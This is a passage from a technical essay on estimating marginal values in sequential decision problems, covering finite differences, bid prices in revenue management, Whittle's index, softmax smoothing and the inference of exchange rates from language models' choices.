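### Choosing and reporting the step

The size of the trade is a better guide to the step size than any rule about accuracy. If the owner sells charge in lots of half a unit, a finite difference with h = 0.5 in the relevant direction gives the value needed, even if there are kinks or jumps within that step. To estimate a local slope, the analyst can start with that step and repeatedly divide it by two or three until noise dominates the estimate.

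A report should give the forward and backward differences at each step size, with standard errors, and the share of paired rollouts in which any action changed. If that share is zero, letting the robot choose again gave the same result as holding its actions fixed. If the forward and backward differences settle on different values as the step shrinks, there is probably a kink. If either one keeps growing as the step shrinks, even with more rollouts, there is probably a jump.

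### Resources that come in whole units

Airlines sell whole seats, so with x seats left, the smallest possible changes are one more seat and one fewer. The forward difference V(x + 1) − V(x) and the backward difference V(x) − V(x − 1) are therefore exact marginal values, not approximations to a derivative.

Revenue management, the practice of deciding which bookings to accept at which prices, uses the backward difference. A bid price is the lowest fare at which the seller will give up a unit of capacity. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) defines it at each point in time as V(x) − V(x − 1), the expected future revenue the seller loses by having one unit fewer.

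Suppose a hotel expects up to two more requests for tonight, each arriving independently with probability 1/2 and worth $200. One empty room is worth $150, because there is a 75 percent chance that somebody asks for it. Two rooms are worth $200. If a guest now offers $120, the hotel should accept if it has two rooms left, because giving one up costs $50, and refuse if it has only one, because giving that up costs $150. With one room left, the forward difference is $50 and the central difference is $100. A manager who used either as the bid price would wrongly accept. The forward difference is the right figure for deciding whether to add a room, for example by paying $40 to have a second one cleaned in time.

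Here the second room is worth less than the first. *Forward ADP III*, a textbook chapter on allocating resources, describes this concave shape as common for trucks, units of blood, water and money. The battery robot's value is convex instead.

A flight network adds a difficulty because one booking may use seats on several flights. Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, study a common rule that sets a bid price for each flight and accepts a booking if its fare is at least the sum of the bid prices along its route. They give an example with two connecting flights, one seat left on each, and two periods to sell them. In the first period, a passenger offers $500 for both flights with probability 0.4, $250 for only the first flight with probability 0.3, or $250 for only the second with probability 0.3. In the second period, a passenger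 offers $500 for both flights with probability 0.8, and otherwise nobody comes.

Keeping both seats for the second period is worth $400. The airline should therefore take $500 in the first period and refuse $250, for an expected revenue of 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 400 = $440. But to refuse $250 for either flight, the airline must set each bid price above $250. The two prices then add up to more than $500, so the airline also turns away the passenger who wants both flights. The highest expected revenue from any pair of bid prices is $400.

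Selling either seat alone costs $400, because the other is then useless, and selling both together also costs $400. Adding the two separate differences gives $800. The correct cost is the difference for the whole booking, V(both seats) − V(no seats). Talluri and van Ryzin attribute the failure partly to the step size, since one seat is a large change when only one is left, and partly to future revenue's dependence on the scarcer of the two seats. They also prove that the problem diminishes with scale. If capacity and demand both grow by a factor θ, the share of revenue lost by using well-chosen fixed bid prices shrinks at least as fast as 1/√θ.

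A bid price that works well may still be a poor estimate of marginal value. If all the passengers who pay high fares book before those who pay low fares, the airline should accept everyone until the plane is full. A bid price of zero achieves that, even though an extra seat has a positive value. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) likewise treats bid prices as thresholds that can earn nearly the best revenue without equalling the cost of lost capacity. The difference matters when a request falls outside the forecast, because an airline relying on the zero bid price would accept a large group at almost any fare.

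Newer systems learn the value of remaining capacity with a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, applies this method to pricing on a network. A program can differentiate the neural network because it accepts fractional inputs, but in a seat-selling problem the training data contain only whole seats. Subtracting its outputs at x and x − 1 uses values fitted in training, while the slope at x depends partly on how the neural network interpolates between whole numbers of seats.

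When there are thousands of units, adding one is a small step, and noise is again the problem. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Large-Scale Fleet Management* describes a model of more than 6,000 drivers at the trucking company Schneider National. The model had to produce the marginal value of drivers based in different places. To check one of those values by simulation, an analyst could add ten drivers in one place and divide the change in the objective by ten. With independent runs, this reduces the variance of the estimate a hundredfold compared with adding one driver, but the result is an average over ten drivers who may not be equally useful.

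### Searching for the payment at which the action switches

Finite differences require the analyst to measure value. If only the robot's actions are visible, the analyst can offer it a payment for the short job and find the amount at which its choice changes. At m = 3, the long job is worth 9 and the short job 7, so the robot with correct scores switches to the short job when the payment reaches 2. At m = 3.1, the switching payment is 2.2. The long job's value therefore rises by 2 more per unit of charge than the short job's.

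That is only a difference between two slopes, and the robot whose jobs both pay an extra 5m would give the same difference. To measure the marginal value of charge itself, the analyst has to find the payment at which the robot will give up some of its charge.

Bisection can find the switching payment. The analyst starts with a payment that is too low and one that is too high, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the switch. Ten trials narrow a range of 8 to less than 0.01. A deterministic policy makes the same choice every time, so each trial takes one decision, with no returns to average. But the result depends on the robot's scores, even if they are wrong. The robot that scores the long job 0.2 too low switches at a payment of 1.8 when m = 3, although the long job is really worth 2 more.

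The finite-difference method works only if the policy responds to the payment. A robot that learned its scores without payments, and has no input for them, does the same job whatever the analyst offers. Taken at face value, this would suggest that no payment could change its choice. If the scores are in units of reward, the analyst can add a one-off payment to the relevant score by hand. If the robot can collect the payment again later, the payment also changes the value of its future choices, so the analyst needs a policy trained or solved for that payment.

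Whittle's index formalizes this search. Peter Whittle introduced it in 1988 for restless bandits, problems in which a controller can work on only a few of its many projects, or "arms", at a time, while the rest keep changing. He considered a single arm and supposed that the controller receives a payment λ for each step it leaves that arm alone. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) defines the index of a state as the smallest payment at which leaving the arm alone is as good as working on it. The controller then works on the arms with the highest indices.

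A machine earns 1 in each step it starts clean and nothing in each step it starts dirty. If the controller cleans it, it starts the next step clean. Otherwise, a dirty machine stays dirty, and a clean one has probability 1/2 of staying clean. The discount factor is 0.9. Let D be how much more a clean machine is worth than a dirty one. Skipping the cleaning reduces discounted future value by 0.9D if the machine is dirty and 0.45D if it is clean.

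When the payment λ is low, the controller always cleans, so D is 1 and the index of the clean state is 0.45. Above 0.45, it stops cleaning machines that are already clean. At the payment where it would also stop cleaning dirty machines, D = 1 + 0.45D, so D is about 1.82. The index of the dirty state is then 0.9 × 1.82, or about 1.64.

A one-time payment for skipping a cleaning would need to reach 0.9 to switch the choice for a dirty machine. The index is higher because the controller can also collect λ for leaving a clean machine alone, which makes a clean machine worth more. An analyst who reports a switching payment should therefore say whether it is one-time or recurring.

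The index also requires the arm to be indexable, meaning that the set of states in which it is best to leave the arm alone only grows as λ rises, from no states to all of them. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) explains that a higher payment can then never switch a state from passive back to active. In the machine example, the set is empty below 0.45, contains only the clean state between 0.45 and 1.64, and contains both states above 1.64.

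This can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a robot works or rests in each of three steps, without discounting, and receives λ for each rest. If it works in the first step, it has nothing left to do and can rest in the other two, for a total of 2λ. If it rests in the first step, it receives a bonus of 1 plus λ, but two urgent repairs then come up, and it loses 10 for each one it skips to rest.

| Payment λ per rest | Best choice in the first step |
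|---|---|
| below −1 | work |
| −1 to 1 | rest |
| 1 to 19 | work |
| above 19 | rest |

Between 1 and 19, the robot works first because that lets it rest twice later. A bisection search that starts from −2 and 20 finds the switch at 19, and one that starts from −2 and 0 finds the switch at −1. If the search starts from 0 and 20, the robot rests at both ends, so the search may report no switch.

*A unifying computations of Whittle's Index for Markovian bandits* (2019) gives a procedure that avoids this mistake. The procedure starts with the best policy for a very low payment, calculates the next payment at which another policy becomes best, and repeats. If each new set of passive states contains the previous one, the arm is indexable, and the index of each state is the payment at which it joined the passive set. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (2020) gives sufficient conditions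 for indexability and an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of states.

These methods need a model of the arm. *NeurWIN* (2021) instead trains a neural network on a simulator. The network gives each state s a number f(s), and the controller works on the arm if f(s) is greater than the cost of doing so (as summarised in *ContextWIN*, 2024). Training uses many costs, each equal to the network's own estimate for some state, so that the network is trained at costs where its choices are about to change. *NeurWIN* proves that a nearly optimal controller of this kind has accurate indices if the arm is strongly indexable, a stricter condition under which the advantage of working always falls as the cost rises.

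Comparing f(s) with a cost allows only one switching point per state, for any arm. If the network were trained on the resting robot, it would still return a single number for the first step, although the best choice there switches three times. To test for indexability, an engineer would have to train separate policies at several fixed payments and check whether any state that is passive at a low payment becomes active at a higher one.

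## Does smoothing the choice of action repair the derivative?

Analysts often deal with kinks like the robot's at m = 2 by replacing the maximum of the action values with a smooth approximation. The approximation has a slope everywhere, but that slope depends on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

### Replacing the maximum

The usual replacement is the log-sum formula

V_τ(m) = τ log Σ exp(Q(m, a)/τ)

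where the sum runs over the available actions a. The number τ > 0, called the temperature, sets the amount of smoothing. To compare V_τ with the true maximum V, we take the largest action value out of the sum:

V_τ(m) = V(m) + τ log Σ exp((Q(m, a) − V(m))/τ)

Each term in the new sum is at most 1, and the best action's term is exactly 1. With n actions, the sum lies between 1 and n, so V_τ is never below V and exceeds it by at most τ log n. For the robot's two jobs and τ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.069.

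Differentiating the formula gives

slope of V_τ = Σ pₐ × (slope of Q(·, a)), where pₐ = exp(Q(m, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(m, b)/τ)

The weights pₐ are the softmax probabilities, so the smoothed slope is an average of the actions' slopes in which better actions count for more.

At m = 2.05 with true scores, the long job is worth 0.1 more than the short one. With τ = 0.1, the long job's weight is 0.73 and the slope is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46. If the robot scores the long job 0.2 too low, the weights swap and the slope falls to 1.54.

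| Temperature τ | Largest excess of V_τ over V | Slope at m = 2.05, true scores | Slope at m = 2.05, wrong scores | Slope at m = 3, true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 2.46 | 1.54 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 2.76 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the reading is as sensitive to errors in the scores as before. At a temperature of 1, the error in the scores hardly matters, but both readings at m = 2.05 are close to 2, which is neither job's slope, and the reading at m = 3 is wrong too. In general, an error e in the difference between two scores changes the smoothed slope by at most e/(4τ) times the difference between the jobs' slopes. Making the reading ten times as stable therefore requires a temperature ten times as high.

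Lowering the temperature τ doesn't help at the tie, m = 2, where the smoothed slope is 2 for every τ. This slope also depends on how the programmer lists the actions. Listing the short job twice leaves the best attainable value unchanged but lowers the slope from 2 to 5/3, because the short job then gets two thirds of the weight.

### A robot that really chooses at random

Suppose the robot picks its job at random with the softmax probabilities. Its expected earnings are Σ pₐQ(m, a), and their slope has two parts, because extra charge changes the probabilities as well as what each job is worth:

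Σ pₐ × (slope of Q(·, a)) + Σ (slope of pₐ) × Q(m, a)

The first part is the slope of the log-sum formula. With two jobs and a probability p of doing the long one, the second part is

p(1 − p) × (difference in slopes / τ) × (difference in values)

At m = 2.1, with true scores and τ = 0.1, p is 0.88. The first part is 2.76 and the second is 0.105 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the slope of expected earnings is about 3.18. This is outside [1, 3], although neither job's earnings rise by more than 3 per unit of charge. The slope is higher because more charge also makes the robot less likely to pick the worse job. At m = 1.9 this effect reverses and the slope is about 0.82.

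Lowering the temperature τ doesn't shrink this overshoot. The slope's peak is about 3.20 for every τ and occurs at m = 2 + 1.2τ, so a lower temperature only moves the peak closer to the tie.

The two slopes differ because the log-sum formula equals expected earnings plus τ times the entropy of the choice. Entropy, −Σ pₐ log pₐ, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. At m = 2.1 the expected earnings are 6.276 and the entropy term adds 0.037, which gives 6.313, more than the best job's 6.3. The log-sum slope is therefore the right marginal value for an agent that receives a bonus for randomness, but an owner who cares only about earnings needs the slope of expected earnings.

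With wrong scores, the smoothed robot's expected earnings can be very steep. At m = 2.1, where the wrong scores tie, their slope is

2 + 0.1/τ

which is 3 at τ = 0.1 and 12 at τ = 0.01. The central difference across the same jump was 2 + 0.1/h, so the temperature plays the part of the step size. Smoothing spreads the jump over a range of charge without removing it. The log-sum formula applied to the wrong scores gives a slope of 2 there at every temperature, with no sign of a jump.

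### Taste shocks in the retirement model

Economists usually derive the log-sum formula by assuming that the agent's payoffs include random shocks. Iskhakov and colleagues give the worker a random bonus for working and another for retiring in each period, and she sees both before she decides. These bonuses, called taste shocks, have an extreme value distribution with scale σ. If they average zero, the log-sum formula with σ in place of τ gives the worker's expected value before she sees them, and softmax gives her probabilities of working and retiring. She still chooses optimally, because the shocks are part of her payoff.

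Her expected marginal value of wealth is then the average of the marginal values of working and retiring, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose she has 30 in period T − 1, just below the retirement threshold of 30.44. Without shocks, she works and her marginal value of wealth is 0.040. With σ = 0.05, she works with probability 56 percent and her expected marginal value is 0.051.

Taste shocks remove the primary kink and weaken the secondary ones. In period T − 5, the consumption of a worker who keeps working has four jumps. Shocks with σ = 0.05 smooth out all four, while σ = 0.01 clearly smooths out only the one at the highest wealth. If her income is also random, σ = 0.01 can be enough. Moderate shocks also greatly reduce the spurious jumps that come from replacing a continuous income distribution with ten values.

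Iskhakov and colleagues prove that the smoothed value in period t differs from the original by at most

σ log 2 × (1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−t))

In the first of 20 periods with β = 0.98, this worst-case bound is about 11.5σ, or 0.12 for σ = 0.01 and 0.58 for σ = 0.05. The second figure is more than half the disutility of a period's work. As σ goes to zero, the smoothed value converges to the original at the same rate for every level of wealth, and the decisions converge wherever the original best decision is unique. But the slope at a kink need not converge to either one-sided slope. In period T − 1, the smoothed slope at the threshold stays at about 0.052, halfway between the worker's 0.039 and the retiree's 0.065, however small σ is.

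They also tested the effect of adding taste shocks to a model that has none. They simulated 50,000 people for 44 periods without them, then estimated the disutility of work from these data with σ fixed at values between 0.001 and 0.05. For a given number of grid points, the error in the estimate was smallest at some positive σ and grew as σ rose above that value. With 50 grid points and σ = 0.01, the error was about the same as with 500 grid points and almost no smoothing.

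The paper's introduction calls the harm from over-smoothing "negligible", but the section on this experiment says that heavy smoothing causes significant bias. The results support the narrower claim that a little smoothing can remove more numerical error than it adds. The experiment also measures error in the estimate of one parameter, using data from people at many levels of wealth. It doesn't measure error in the marginal value of wealth near a threshold, where smoothing changes that value most.

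### Other ways to add noise

Extreme value shocks are convenient, but any continuous noise will do if its distribution doesn't depend on the charge. When we add such noise to the scores and take the highest total, the slope of the expected maximum is still, by the envelope theorem, the average of the jobs' slopes, weighted by how often each job has the highest total. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each true score, the long job comes out highest 76 percent of the time at m = 2.05, and the slope is 2.52 instead of 2.46.

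*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes both constructions and notes that a mixture of agents with different Gaussian utilities need not behave like any single agent of that kind. An analyst who pools several training runs and fits one temperature to their combined choices could therefore be describing a robot that none of the runs produced.

The noise can also be in the state. If the robot's charge is uniformly distributed within h of m, the slope of the average value at m is exactly the central difference with step h. For this robot, the log-sum formula with τ = 0.1 is equivalent to noise in the charge with a standard deviation of about 0.09. An engineer who knows how much the charge varies therefore has a reason to choose one temperature over another.

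Real noise of this kind may make artificial smoothing unnecessary in principle. In *Solving Dynamic Discrete Choice Models Using Smoothing and Sieve Methods*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2020) distinguish the value in a known state, which has kinks, from its expectation before the random part of the state is known. The expectation is smooth if the relevant distributions are. But a computer estimates it from a finite number of random draws, and each draw adds a kink. Kristensen and colleagues therefore replace the maximum in the simulation with the log-sum formula, which adds a bias that they control by choosing a small enough temperature. The derivative of the exact expectation exists here, and the smoothing removes kinks introduced by the simulation.

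Engineers also smooth policies that switch at a threshold. Roy, Borkar and colleagues (2019), in *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, consider problems such as a queue that accepts customers of a given class only while its length s is below a threshold k. They want to improve k by following the slope of average reward, but a step function has no useful slope. So they replace the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and reject a customer with probability

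1 / (1 + exp(−(s − k − 0.5)))

This is 18 percent one place below the threshold and 62 percent one place above it. They considered a narrower curve that would approximate the step better. But its slope is zero except close to the threshold, and the sigmoid converged better in their simulations.

Roy and colleagues also admit that some of their earlier papers mistakenly left a term out of the slope, and that restoring it hardly changed performance. A search for a good threshold can succeed with an inaccurate slope as long as its sign is usually right. Calculating what a place in the queue is worth also requires the size of the slope to be right.

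### Gradients through sampled tokens

A language model normally picks each token at random from a softmax distribution, and the rest of its answer depends on that choice. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) ask whether ordinary training nevertheless computes something like the slope of the model's value. They study methods such as GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, without training a separate network to estimate values.

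Their exact result is for a differentiable rollout, where each action is a smooth function of the state and of noise with a fixed distribution, and the next state and the reward are smooth too. We can then hold the noise fixed and differentiate the return from one run with respect to the state, working backwards from the end. The average of these derivatives over many runs is the slope of the policy's value.

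When the battery robot's choice of job is discrete, averaging the slopes of individual runs understates the slope of expected earnings. At m = 2.1, with the noise in each run held fixed, each run has a slope of 1 or 3, depending on the job, and the average is 2.76. The slope of expected earnings is 3.18. The difference of 0.42 comes from runs in which slightly more charge would have changed the job. Derivatives taken within a run omit the effect of that change.

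A transformer, the usual type of language model, has a partial way round this. When it processes a token, it can also draw on its internal activations at earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. Automatic differentiation follows those connections while treating the sampled tokens as fixed. What it misses is the effect of an earlier activation on which token comes next. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing effect at each step by

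C √(H / log |V|)

where H is the entropy of the choice of token and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the model is nearly certain of its next token, H is close to zero and so is the bound.

The constant C depends on the temperature τ. The proof replaces the sampled token with a softmax-weighted mixture of tokens, whose sensitivity to the scores is proportional to 1/τ, and absorbs this factor into C. The bound is informative at a fixed temperature, but we can't learn about a greedy policy by holding C fixed and letting τ go to zero. If two tokens tie, each keeps a probability of 1/2 at every temperature, so the entropy doesn't fall, while the sensitivity of the mixture grows without limit as τ falls.

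The bound can also be loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, moving from an even split between two tokens to a split of 99 to 1 lowers the square root from 0.25 to 0.07, but it lowers the sensitivity of the mixture by a factor of 25. In a long answer, the errors from later tokens add up, and attention can magnify them.

Even if the error were tiny at every step, that would only describe local slopes in a relaxed model, which passes mixtures of tokens forward, while the real model picks one token. At τ = 0.01 and m = 2.05, the robot with wrong scores has almost no entropy. Its local slope is very close to 1, and the missing part is less than 0.001. Yet its earnings rise steeply by about 0.2 around m = 2.1. When entropy is low, a very small change probably won't alter the choice, but a slightly larger one still can.

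Asadulaev and colleagues tested their theory on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with a billion parameters. The model had to copy one of four labels, A to D, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct label. To predict how much each checkpoint would gain from reinforcement learning, they combined the strength of its slope signal with its room for improvement. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60. They describe the set-up as "controlled and partially toy-like". They chose a reward that varies smoothly with the model's scores, which let them measure the slopes exactly but leaves out the harder case in which the reward depends on the answer the model writes.

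### When the temperature belongs to the agent

The obvious objection to smoothing a deterministic policy is that the marginal value then depends on the temperature τ. With true scores, the greedy robot always does the long job at m = 2.05. The log-sum formula gives its marginal value of charge as anything between 2 and 3, depending on τ, and the robot's behavior could not show which τ is right. A smoothed value such as 2.46 therefore describes a different agent. At τ = 0.1, for example, the smoothed robot would do the short job 27 percent of the time, while the real one would never do it.

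I would accept this objection for a policy that never randomises, unless the noise stands for real uncertainty about the state.

This objection is much weaker when the policy was trained or deployed with random choice. If training rewarded entropy at a rate of τ, the log-sum formula describes what training maximised, and its slope is the marginal value of that objective. If the deployed robot picks its jobs at random with τ = 0.1, then 3.18 at m = 2.1 describes its actual earnings. However, the temperature in the formula has to match the one used in deployment, because a policy that trains with random choice and then runs greedily has the earnings of a greedy policy, including the jumps.

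Random choices also reveal how strongly an agent prefers one option. Under softmax, the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, equal the difference in value divided by τ. Take the agent that chose features (4, 1) over (2, 2), and (2, 2) over (3, 1), which put its exchange rate p between 1 and 2. Suppose it makes the first choice 88 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so

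2w₁ − w₂ = 2τ and w₂ − w₁ = τ

The solution is w₁ = 3τ and w₂ = 4τ, so the temperature τ cancels and p = 4/3. The two frequencies therefore determine a single value of p instead of an interval. Assuming equal Gaussian noise would give 1.34, so the shape of the noise hardly matters here.

The size of the noise matters more. If the second choice were twice as noisy as the first, the same frequencies would imply p = 1.5. We still can't distinguish the battery robot from one whose jobs both pay an extra 5m from the frequencies alone.

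### Exchange rates from language models' choices

Several recent studies infer preferences from language models' choices, and most depend on this link between frequency and intensity. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, make it explicit. They ask a model to choose between investments by replying with a single letter, and treat the model's scores for the letters as utilities. Softmax sampling is then exactly a random utility model, in which an agent adds extreme value noise to each utility and chooses the option with the highest total. They point out that as the temperature goes to zero, choices reveal only the ranking of the options.

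The scores were read directly from open models and estimated from repeated choices for closed ones. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. The rankings were fairly stable, but the intensities of preference weren't. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of preference between the first two. Calculating an exchange rate between risk and return uses those intensities. It also assumes that one unit of utility corresponds to the same difference in scores in every prompt, which the softmax formula doesn't guarantee.

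*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a Gaussian utility with its own mean and variance, and fits these means and variances to a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, estimating each pair's choice probability from the share of choices over ten repetitions. The distances between outcomes come from pairs on which the language model's answers vary, so if every choice were unanimous and the ranking consistent, the fit could recover only the order of the outcomes.

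Ten repetitions measure that variation only roughly. If an option's true probability of being chosen is 73 percent, the estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and an option with a true probability of 95 percent has about a 60 percent chance of being chosen all ten times. Variation can also come from the order of presentation. The education study combines answers from both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent on every pair, the same as an indifferent model.

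Checks on these fits often test only the ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted rankings pass a threshold of 85 percent accuracy on pairs left out of the fit. Stretching some of the distances between outcomes without changing their order would leave that accuracy unchanged. The paper also includes a more demanding test, in which the model is promised that a sponsor will fund an outcome if its work wins a competition. Comparing the work done for high-utility and low-utility outcomes, the paper reports a gap between fitted utility and behaviour.

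An exchange rate can also be estimated without choice frequencies. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 dilemmas and estimated how much the models would pay for features such as a harbour view. They ran the main experiments at temperature 0, so repeating a dilemma would reveal little about how strongly a model prefers one room. The estimates come from varying the rooms and prices and seeing where the choice switches, as with the inequalities for a deterministic agent.

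They fit a softmax model to these choices and attribute the variability to sampling noise. At temperature 0 there should be almost no sampling noise, so the fitted noise mostly measures how far the choices depart from a fixed price for each feature. If one set of prices explained all 240 choices, the fitted weights would grow without limit, and a range of prices would explain the choices equally well.
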